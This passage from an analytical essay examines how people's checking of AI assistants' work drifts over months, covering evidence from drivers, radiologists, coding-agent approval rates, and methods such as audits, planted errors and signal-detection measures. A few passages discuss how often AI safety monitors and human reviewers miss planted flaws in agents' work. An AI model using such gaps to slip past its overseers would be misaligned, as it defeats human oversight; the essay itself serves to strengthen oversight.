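Whether complacency develops may depend on how the system behaves. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla users described becoming complacent with Autopilot over time, to the point of going 44 miles without looking up. They didn't describe this with Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of a more ambitious system. That would fit the loop if the Beta made enough obvious mistakes to keep them watching, but their recollections can't establish the reason.

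### Professionals with years of use

Outside software and driving, the people with the longest experience were interviewed but not tracked over time. For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr, Rooks and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts had come to trust the system over time, even though they could point to its flaws. Such trust can be reasonable, since a planner can know what a system gets wrong and rely on it for the rest.

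Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted trust among the experts, who found it harder to understand and control. In the model, by contrast, an upgrade lowers scrutiny because it leaves fewer errors on the record. For these experts, change itself seems to have reduced trust, so an update might make people warier for a while even if it reduces errors.

The experts also overrode decisions they knew to be correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. Using the override rate to measure distrust or errors caught would miscount these cases. The formula for the share rejected works only if every rejected decision is an error, but in real workplaces people often reject correct decisions too.

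Medicine has similar evidence. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that with continued use they learned where the AI tended to go wrong on chest X-rays. They rechecked those findings carefully and moved faster through the rest. This is the specific trust that Lee and See recommended, and if the radiologists are right about the error patterns, it is a good use of their time. But they can only learn the patterns of errors that are discovered, so a kind of error they have never caught would be in the part they now read quickly.

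Few professionals report checking less, but people don't always know when their attention has slipped. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that detects bleeding in the brain, 4 of 65 radiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI had found nothing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the programmers who missed silent defects were usually confident in the result.

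Hospital records could provide much better evidence than surveys, because AI systems now draft clinical notes that doctors correct before signing. Comparing the draft with the signed note shows what the doctor changed, and an independent reader could find the errors that remain. *For the record*, a review of these systems, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

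That seven-eighths figure comes from a single measurement. If the same doctors removed seven-eighths of the errors in their first month but only half of them a year later, that would be strong evidence of drift. But *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* reports that little research has compared real drafts with the final notes even once.

### What else changes over the months

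The Anthropic users who reached 750 sessions are an unusual group. Someone who signed up after 19 September 2025 and reached 750 sessions before the report came out in mid-February must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. People who work that way may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning.

The auto-approval rate can rise over time solely because some users leave. Suppose 100 people start using a tool, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 quit because they find the constant prompts tiresome, the rate rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), even though nobody has changed their approval habits.

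Staff turnover can also make trust appear to fall. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth. If every fifth saw the same number of suggestions, the average would be about 25%. If the lowest-performing fifth then quit, the average would drop to 21%, and a manager might conclude that the staff were losing trust in the AI.

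The work people give Claude also changes over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. The average task became 27% more valuable, by Anthropic's estimate of what a freelancer would charge, so easier work isn't a safe explanation for the rise in approvals. But a wrong sentence in a report is usually harder to notice than a program that fails, so an approval rate averaged over both kinds of work will change as their proportions change.

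Users also get better at asking for what they want. In the same sessions, people whom Claude rated as novices at their task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or above. These figures account for the type and value of the task. If experience makes people better at directing the agent, its true error rate on their work will fall, and they should check its work less than a beginner using the same tool.

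Better models also lengthen turns, and they do so for everyone at once. Anthropic tried to separate this effect from growing trust by looking at the longest 0.1% of turns, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so the company argues that capability can't be the only cause. That seems right, but growing trust isn't the only other possible cause. Anthropic improves the product daily, and people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users had doubled, and a sudden loss of trust seems an unlikely explanation.

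Fatigue can look like drift when heavy users have longer sessions. Suppose everyone catches 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late, as in Anthropic's experiment, and recovers fully overnight. Someone who sees only early prompts catches 17%, while someone who sees equal numbers of early and late prompts catches 11%. If experienced users work in longer sessions, they will seem to have become less careful over the months, even though they start each day as alert as beginners.

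Changes to the product can also make later records impossible to compare with earlier ones. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. From then on, an action that goes ahead without a prompt is weak evidence of whether the user would have allowed it.

Researchers could adjust for most of these changes if they had enough detail about users, tasks and model versions, but missing outcomes are a harder problem. Anthropic doesn't observe what happens to the work after a session ends, so it judges success from evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved code and the user's confirmation. If a user overlooks an error and confirms that everything works, the session can count as a success, just as the analyst counts a wrong figure she didn't catch as a correct one.

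## How to measure drift across sessions

If the analyst checks less than she used to, she may be responding sensibly to a better assistant, or she may be drifting. To find out which, her firm has to know how many errors the assistant makes and how many get past her. A colleague can measure both by comparing two random samples with the filings, one from the assistant's original drafts and one from her finished briefs. If q is the share of figures that are wrong in the drafts, and ε is the share still wrong in the finished briefs, her catch rate is

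$$s = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

The table gives some possible results for an analyst whose checking threshold is 2%.

| What happened | Wrong in drafts (q) | Wrong in finished briefs (ε) | Catch rate (s) | Figures approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She checks everything | 4% | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| The assistant improves, and she still checks everything | 1% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| The assistant improves, and she checks less | 1% | 0.75% | 25% | 99.75% |
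| The assistant stays the same, and she checks less | 4% | 3% | 25% | 99% |

Only the last row describes drift. The catch rate and the number of escaped errors, taken alone, are no better than the approval rate for identifying it, because both get worse even when she is right to check less.

Lijo recommends that auditors not know whether AI helped with the work they review. To measure drift, they also shouldn't know which month the work comes from. Waiting for people to find errors takes less effort than auditing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects and how long it takes to find them. But people have had less time to find defects in recent work, so the latest month will usually appear to have the fewest. It is fairer to count only the defects that people find within, say, 90 days of the work being done.

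The firm also needs a record of how sure the assistant sounds. It could ask the assistant the same questions every week, once from the analyst's account and once from a new account with no history, and score how confident the wording of each answer is. If the answers from both accounts start to sound surer, the vendor has probably changed the model. If only the answers from her account do, the cause is probably something in her history. The firm should score right and wrong answers separately, because an average doesn't show whether the assistant sounds surer when it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives cases in which people do better with a less accurate AI because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. A scoring program may still rate a phrase's confidence differently than the analyst would.

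### Asking people what they believe

Most trust questionnaires are too vague to show whether trust matches accuracy. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-item scale developed with 1,000 Americans, about half of whom had used a language model. The scale measures how close people feel to these models and how much they rely on them. One item reads "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". An analyst who trusts her assistant blindly and one who checks every figure could both agree with that. De Duro and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so we don't know how much a person's score would vary over several months if nothing had changed.

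A total trust score can hide changes in opposite directions. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable but grew more doubtful about how securely it handles data. Trust scores can also mislead about how much people rely on AI. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because it was socially easier to ask.

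To measure the loop, it is better to ask the analyst how many of the next 1,000 figures she expects to be wrong. This makes it easier to express the difference between 1% and 0.5%, which people may ignore on a percentage slider. She should answer before each session, so that her answer can be used to predict how she checks. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise tests whether the trust people report after one decision predicts whether they accept the AI's advice on the next.

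Her firm can then compare her answer with the audit. In their dot experiment, Li and Steyvers measured the mismatch with a version of the calibration error used for models. At each level of the AI's stated confidence, they compared the share of answers that were right with the share that people judged to be right. This works when the AI is wrong half the time, but not when errors are rare. An analyst who thinks each figure has a 96% chance of being right will judge every figure to be right, and so will one who thinks the chance is 99%. Her firm should therefore use her stated estimate, e, and record q − e. If the drafts contain 4% errors and she expects 1%, she overtrusts the AI by 3 percentage points. The firm should keep the sign, because a negative difference means distrust.

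### Watching how people check

The time people spend checking and fixing an AI's work is easy to log, but a decrease is hard to interpret because practice makes people faster, better drafts need fewer repairs, and people are right to check less when errors become rarer.

Counting keystrokes or clicks can be misleading. When the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed a silent defect, they spent 62% of the task without typing, presumably reading or thinking, compared with about 43% when they missed one. Eye tracking was no more dependable. Across all participants, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect, but among those who had fixed one defect and missed another, their eyes settled on more points per minute when they fixed it. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish the two outcomes.

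People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, as long as the researchers compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they fixed it. They gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. But people who generally gave high ratings didn't spend more time checking than people who gave low ones. A fall in one analyst's ratings might therefore be a useful warning, unless her standard for thoroughness has fallen too.

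### Planting errors

Researchers can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors, but the rate depends heavily on which errors they plant. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI-generated ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

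Measured drift also depends on the kind of error planted. Lijo's AI reviewer corrected 89% of figures that came from the wrong company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error. If a firm plants wrong-company figures in January and transposed digits in June, its analysts will seem to have become careless even if their checking hasn't changed. The firm should prepare one pool of errors in advance and draw from it at random in both months. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Lijo planned to check this but couldn't, because the model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

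Planting errors also raises the error rate. If the firm adds five to the analyst's weekly hundred figures, the share that are wrong rises from 4% to about 9%, and the measurement itself may lead her to check more. The firm can't tell her which planted errors she caught or missed until the study is over, because that would give her ground-truth feedback. Someone has to remove the ones she missed before the brief goes out.

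*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a broader measure, the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. This suits a company that wants to know how safe its whole process is, but it could hide drift. Suppose the monitor and the reviewers each miss half the flaws, independently, so that 25% get through. If the monitor improves to missing only 30% while the reviewers slip to missing 83%, about 25% still get through.

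### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting more

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time, which could be a sign of fatigue. But people can disagree less because they have become worse at spotting errors, or because they now need stronger evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates these two causes, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

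Let H, the hit rate, be the share of right outputs that a person accepts. Let F, the false-alarm rate, be the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The function z turns each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

The number d′ measures how well the person tells right outputs from wrong ones, and is zero if they can't. The criterion, c, is negative if they lean towards accepting outputs and positive if they lean towards rejecting them.

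One group in Li and Steyvers' dot experiment had an AI that typically stated 73% confidence when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the group's hit rate rose from 72% to 90%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 18%. So d′ rose from 0.58 + 0.05 = 0.63 to 1.28 + 0.92 = 2.20, while c hardly moved, from −0.27 to −0.18. These people had become far better at judging the AI, but the approval rate would barely have shown it. Half of the AI's answers were right, so the group accepted 60% of all answers at first and 54% at the end. (Both values of d′ are approximate, because they come from rates pooled over people with different criteria.)

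Accepting AI advice more readily isn't always bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. That gives a d′ of only 0.43, which means they were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of 0.63, which means they were reluctant to take any. They ended up right in about 52% of these disagreements, but would have been right in about 62% if they had always switched.

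Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands can't be fully analyzed with the same method because Anthropic didn't report how often the testers approved harmless commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late, so F rose from 83% to 95%. Suppose they approved 97% of harmless commands early on, the same as ordinary users' approval rate for all prompts. If they still approved 97% late in the session, d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and they had nearly stopped telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they approved 99.5% by then, d′ didn't change, and they had only become more willing to approve commands. Each session contained many harmless prompts, so the testers' logs could probably show which happened.

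Signal detection suits judgments made by eye better than lookups. If the analyst opens a quarter of the filings and accepts the remaining figures unchecked, she accepts all the correct figures, so her d′ is infinite even though she also accepts 75% of the wrong ones. The catch rate is a better measure for checks like this.

### How many errors it takes

Suppose a firm wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the fall is real, the number of errors it needs in each period is about

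$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. For a fall from 17% to 5%, this comes to about 105 planted errors before and another 105 after. If the firm planted one a week in the analyst's work, each period would last two years. Relying on real errors wouldn't help much. At an error rate of 4%, auditors would have to go through about 2,600 figures to find 105, which is six months of her work.

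A collapse is much easier to detect. If her catch rate fell from 90% to 25%, about a dozen planted errors in each period would be enough to show it. So a firm can find out whether one person has mostly stopped checking, but it has to pool results from many people to detect a smaller decline.

Pooling data across people can also mislead, because a few people may account for most of the change. Lijo simulated studies in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each and AI affected some workers more than others. Treating all 240 tasks as independent produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time. Recalculating the result with each worker left out in turn, and basing the interval on how much the results varied, raised this to 95%.

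Showing that it is safe to stop checking takes even more work. If the true error rate were exactly at the threshold, q†, the chance of finding no errors in k thoroughly audited drafts would be (1 − q†)^k. For that chance to be at most 5%,

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q^\dagger)} \approx \frac{3}{q^\dagger}.$$

A threshold of 0.85% requires the 352 clean drafts mentioned earlier, or 35 weeks of work at ten drafts a week. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% should pass, but it has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. Allowing one error raises the number of drafts to about 560. The count also applies only to one kind of task and one version of the assistant, which could be updated before the analyst finishes. The test is far more practical when lower stakes allow a threshold of 4.5%, which requires only about 67 clean drafts.

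### Clues in what reviewers write

Detecting drift from the comments people already write would take much less work. Yu and colleagues tried this with 10,104 comments from the GitHub reviewers whose approval of AI-written code rose with experience. The researchers expected the comments to become vaguer and more repetitive, so they measured the variety of the vocabulary, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether a comment asked a question or requested a change. None of the four measures declined over time, even when they excluded very short comments.

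A less direct method, comparing sentence embeddings, did find a change. Sentence embeddings turn each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between a reviewer's earlier and later comments was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when the researchers shuffled that reviewer's comments. Reviewers had changed in different directions, so averages across all of them showed little change.

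Approval usually changed before language did, so changes in language didn't give early warning. Yu and colleagues tested whether past changes in one measure helped predict later changes in another. Changes in approval predicted later changes in how often comments referred to specific code, but there was only weak evidence of the reverse. The embedding distance didn't predict approval.

The researchers also trained a small program on the embeddings to tell whether five consecutive comments came from the first or second half of a reviewer's comments. It scored 0.74 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of late groups it found with how often its "late" labels were right. A program that always answered "late" would have scored 0.71. The trained program found 88% of the late groups, but it also labelled about 62% of the early ones late. Even a correct "late" label doesn't show that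 a reviewer has become careless, because a reviewer who moves to a different part of a project will write different comments while checking just as hard.

Categorizing what people say to the AI gives results that are easier to understand. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed conversations for a month and found that people's agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while their independent thinking stayed at around 7%. But agreeing more is reasonable if the AI is usually right, so this measure needs an accompanying audit, as approval rates do.

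### An experiment that could identify the loop

Records alone are unlikely to show that trust and checking affect each other, because assistants, tasks and users all change at the same time. An experiment could, but most trials aren't designed for it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the algorithm.

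Randomising each decision separately is a mistake because it can underestimate effects that grow with exposure. Suppose confident wording immediately makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept a figure, and another 20 points more likely once they are used to it, for a full effect of 30 points. If a trial chose the wording of each draft at random, people would see confident wording only half the time and get only half as used to it, so the trial would estimate an effect of about 20 points.

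Their solution is to randomise people, and to start or stop the treatment at different times for different groups. In their design the treatment is access to an algorithm, but the same approach would work for confident wording. Participants could check 100 AI-drafted figures a week against company filings for eight weeks. The researchers would prepare the drafts in advance, with 4% of figures wrong throughout. Every group would get the same figures and errors, and only the wording would differ. The catch rates in the table are invented to illustrate the pattern expected from the loop without feedback.

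| Wording in weeks 1–6 | Wording in weeks 7–8 | Catch rate in weeks 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 50% |
| Plain | Confident | 45% |
| Confident | Confident | 30% |
| Confident | Plain | 38% |

In this example, confident wording lowers the catch rate by 5 points when people first meet it, from 50% to 45%. Six weeks of getting used to it lower the rate by another 15 points, to 30%. The best evidence for the loop would come from people who went back to plain wording. In the last two weeks, they see the same drafts as people who had plain wording all along, yet their catch rate is 12 points lower. If wording affected only the immediate decision, that gap would be close to zero.

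Each week, a randomly chosen half of each group would also learn how many of their figures had been wrong in the drafts. They would see only the count, because a list of the errors would also teach them where to look. If missed errors drive the loop, this feedback should shrink the lasting effect of confident wording, and people given plain wording should keep checking for longer with feedback than without it.

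Missed errors have to cost participants enough to make checking worthwhile. If a look-up takes a minute and each missed error costs a participant about 50 minutes' pay, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2%, and the true error rate is well above that. The researchers would have to make all the deductions at the end of the study, since a smaller payment in week three would reveal the errors.

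To detect a 10-point difference between two groups, the study would need about 390 errors in each group if the errors were independent. They aren't, because some people are more careful than others. Each person would see eight errors in the last two weeks. If the correlation between one person's results were 0.3, each group would need about 1,200 errors, or 150 people. Testing four wording schedules, each with and without feedback, would therefore take 1,200 people. At up to $800 per person, the total cost would be just under $1 million.

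Participants would state their believed error rate every week, and the software would record which filings they opened. This would test the assumption that the model of the loop depends on most. If 4% of figures are wrong, someone who opens a quarter of the filings will find errors in about 1% of all figures. If she then believes the error rate is about 1% rather than 4%, she is counting unchecked figures as correct.

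Eight weeks might be too short for the experiment. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites advice that studies need at least four weeks for non-linear changes to appear, but in one run of the model, checking took more than a year and a half to collapse. So even if the experiment found no lasting effect, a slower loop would still be possible. The experiment also couldn't show whether trust makes an assistant sound more confident, because the researchers would write the assistant's wording in advance.

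One more session could help separate false beliefs about the error rate from lost attention. The researchers would tell everyone that 4% of the figures had been wrong all along, then give them another hundred to check. Only people who had stopped opening filings because they misjudged the error rate should then start again.

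## Which interventions weaken the loop

The simplest way to weaken the loop is to tell people how often the assistant is wrong. This requires measuring the error rate, and it helps only those who check too little because they misjudge it. Other interventions change how the assistant expresses uncertainty, how much effort checking takes, what people learn afterwards, or which decisions reach them.

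Airports have planted fake weapons in screeners' X-ray images for years, but nearly all experiments with AI users lasted a single session. These experiments can show that an intervention changes what people accept or check during that session, but it is mostly unknown whether it slows drift over months.

### Showing where the doubt is

Suppose the analyst's assistant marked 10 of each week's 100 figures as doubtful, and three of the four errors were among them. The analyst could catch those three by opening ten filings, which would take half an hour. The 90 unmarked figures would contain one error, a rate of 1.1%, so with a threshold of 2% she would be right not to check them.

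People don't necessarily use such information this way. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that got four of them wrong. One group saw only the model's answers. The others also saw how uncertain the model was, shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word that darkened as uncertainty rose. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

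None of the displays made people check more. People with step-by-step scores checked less than those with no scores. They opened links on an estimated 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Some of the paper's figures for clicks conflict, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about the same whether the model was right or wrong. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

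The step-by-step scores may have made checking more selective, since people who saw them searched more often when the model was wrong. They were also about as accurate as the others with fewer look-ups, which might be acceptable for a single question. Over months of work, though, users also learn from outside checks how often the assistant is wrong. The displays differed in format as well as detail, so the experiment can't show that scoring each step is the wrong level of detail in general.

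If the analyst checked only the marked figures, she could also fail to notice the marks becoming less reliable. If an update left only two of the four errors marked, 2.2% of the unmarked figures would be wrong, which is above her threshold. But she would find two errors a week instead of three, and might well conclude that the assistant had improved. To avoid this, she would also have to look up a few unmarked figures at random.

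### Responding to the user's trust

An assistant could also intervene only when someone's trust is unusually high or low. In *Adjust for Trust*, practising doctors diagnosed synthetic patients and other participants answered science questions. Each person answered 30 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and stated confidence. After each question, they learned who was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

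In one experiment, the AI gave a reason why its answer might be wrong whenever a person's trust was at 9 or 10. People then accepted 10% to 23% less of its wrong advice, depending on the task, and their accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. In another, the AI gave reasons in favour of its answer when trust was 4 or below, and people rejected 13% to 31% less of its correct advice. Combining the two methods kept both benefits. Forcing a ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but when trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help.

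Those experiments used a simulated AI, but the last one used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each of two groups. When trust was high, over-reliance was 56.4% without the adaptive explanations and 42.4% with them. When trust was low, people rejected 65.1% of correct advice without the explanations and 44.4% with them.

These differences are large, but with so few people their true size is uncertain. The comparison also isn't fully random, because an explanation on one question can change who reports high trust on the next. The method relied on people reporting their trust every time. When the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, their best estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.51.

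A fixed cut-off also treats high trust as a problem even when the assistant deserves it. The analyst's firm could instead compare her estimate of the error rate with the audited rate, and intervene only when her estimate is too low. A ten-second pause on every figure would take her 17 minutes a week and might get her to read more carefully, but she still couldn't tell which year's column a number came from without opening the filing.

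Another way to adjust trust is to show people how the model itself is changing. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a display of six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. For each trait, they found the average difference, v, between a model's internal activity when it showed the trait and when it showed the opposite. If a is the activity just before a reply, the trait's score is

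$$x = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which measures how far the model's current state points in the direction of the trait.

In one study, 246 participants each had two ten-minute chats with a chatbot and then rated its traits. In the second chat, some saw trait scores for the chatbot that updated after every message, some saw only the scores from before the conversation, and some saw none. Ratings were 0.36 standard deviations closer to the scores among people who saw either display than among those who saw none, and 0.32 closer with the updating display than with the fixed one. Only people who saw no scores became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

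But Karny and colleagues judged people's accuracy by the same kind of score that the display showed. One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and they counted this as a mistake because its empathy score was negative throughout the conversation. The participant's description may have been more accurate than the score. Expressed confidence wasn't one of the six traits, and the researchers didn't measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers. A similar display might alert the analyst when an update changes her assistant's tone, though only a developer with access to the model's internals could build it.

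### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept an output, such as giving their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that forcing works more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

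*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports that forcing also failed in an experiment with physicians whose diagnostic AI malfunctioned. The physicians had to make their own assessment, which took extra time but didn't make their oversight more effective. The paper suggests that this step might still help them keep their diagnostic skills. That could matter more over years than in one session.

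Long outputs allow other kinds of cognitive forcing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before making a final judgment, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third had to do both.

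The only significant difference in over-reliance was between people who examined assumptions, who over-relied least, and people who answered what-if questions, who over-relied most. The experiment therefore shows that questions about assumptions work better than what-if questions, but not that either works better than no question. Participants still rated the what-if questions more helpful, so a firm shouldn't choose between such prompts by asking staff which they prefer.

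Forcing seems most promising for errors that people can find by thinking, such as a missing step in a plan. People usually can't find a wrong operating income that way. If the analyst has to write down her own figure before she sees the assistant's, she must open the filing. This makes her check, but it takes the same three minutes as before, so the assistant no longer saves her time on that figure.

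### Making checks easier

Making an AI's work easier to check is useful even to someone who trusts the AI exactly as much as they should. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

The model of the analyst's loop gives an idea of how much it could help to make errors easier to find. In Lijo's example, when a draft contains an error, finding it takes 5 minutes on average, and the checking threshold is 0.85%. If a better interface halves that time, the threshold halves too, and the analyst keeps checking at error rates down to 1.7% instead of 3.4%. With an assistant that makes errors in 3% of drafts, she would then continue checking instead of eventually stopping, and the share of drafts that go out with an error would fall from 3% to about 0.5%. Easier checks alone won't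 make someone who has already stopped start again, but the share of missed errors she must hear about before she resumes falls from 28% to 14%.

If the assistant linked every figure to the right page of the filing and each look-up took 30 seconds, the analyst could check all 100 figures in 50 minutes instead of five hours. The link would have to show the column headings. If it highlighted only the matching number, she could confirm a figure from the wrong year.

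An interface can make sources more visible without making checks easier. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits a language model's answer and its source papers into separate claims. The interface shows which claims in the answer have support and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to edit an AI-written text about Mars missions, and edited another text with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to source passages. They had about 20 minutes for each text.

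PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by comparing the words of the original text with those of the edited one, where 1 means no change. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People also found PaperTrail harder to use, and more than half mentioned the shortage of time. One wrote that they depended on the AI more because they were short of time.

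The lack of editing is weak evidence that people didn't check, because someone who verifies a text and finds it correct will also leave it alone, which counts as complete reliance under this measure. One participant reported making no edits but questioning the model to verify its answers, though answers from the same model aren't independent evidence. Still, the result fits what the analyst did when their calendar was full. If people become more doubtful but have no more time, they may hand in the same work and feel worse about it.

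### Audits and planted errors

Feedback addresses the loop most directly because it can correct a false belief about the error rate. It worked well in single sessions, both in Jones and colleagues' experiments with advisors and in Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers.

Random audits could provide the same kind of feedback at work, but auditors should report an error rate rather than just list the errors they find. In the model, an analyst who has stopped checking an assistant with a 3% error rate resumes only if she learns of at least 28% of the errors she missed. If an auditor rechecks a tenth of her drafts and sends her a list of errors, she learns of only about a tenth of those she missed, and may assume the unaudited drafts are correct. A report that says "Three of the 100 drafts I checked were wrong, so expect about 30 in every 1,000" gives her an estimate of the true error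 rate for the same amount of work. Researchers have not yet tested whether such reports keep people checking for months.

Planted errors measure the reviewer, not the assistant. If the analyst finds errors in 1% of figures but catches only a quarter of the planted ones, she can divide 1% by a quarter to estimate the assistant's true error rate at about 4%. This corrects the mistake that drives the loop, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

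They may also keep people looking. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected targets less reliably when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They were more willing to answer that no target was present, and they looked directly at fewer objects. As her assistant improves and its errors become rarer, the analyst could therefore catch a smaller share of them, even if her attitude to it stays the same.

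Airport X-ray machines counter screeners' tendency to miss rare targets by projecting fictitious weapons into images of real bags. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners learn immediately when they have caught one, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must take more training. The paper also reports experiments in which planted trials improved the detection of rare targets. Planted errors are therefore the best-established remedy here, but the evidence comes from searching images rather than reading an AI's work.

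Planted errors in an office would have the same weakness as the airport system's planted images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that screeners recognise some of these images as artificial. Others show weapons in places that terrorists would avoid because a weapon there is too easy to find. An analyst could become good at spotting her firm's planted errors without getting better at spotting the assistant's.

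People may also notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed much less with planted errors than with correct AI ratings, but they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of other cases. A firm should therefore count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer corrects it.

Planted errors are already compulsory outside airports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* explains that US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but doesn't disclose. Its authors have tested two AI companies' automated monitors by planting failures in records of AI agents' work, but they found no published test of the human safety reviewers behind those monitors.

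Planting errors to keep an analyst alert wastes more of her effort when the assistant is rarely wrong. If the assistant is wrong 4% of the time, her extra checking also catches real errors, but if it is wrong 0.1% of the time, she spends most of her effort on errors that her own firm planted.

### Later outcomes and understanding

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that most reviewers of AI-written code became more lenient. It proposes, but doesn't test, a dashboard that shows each reviewer how their approval rate has changed, next to the defects that people later found in the code. A similar dashboard could help an analyst who never learns what became of her briefs.

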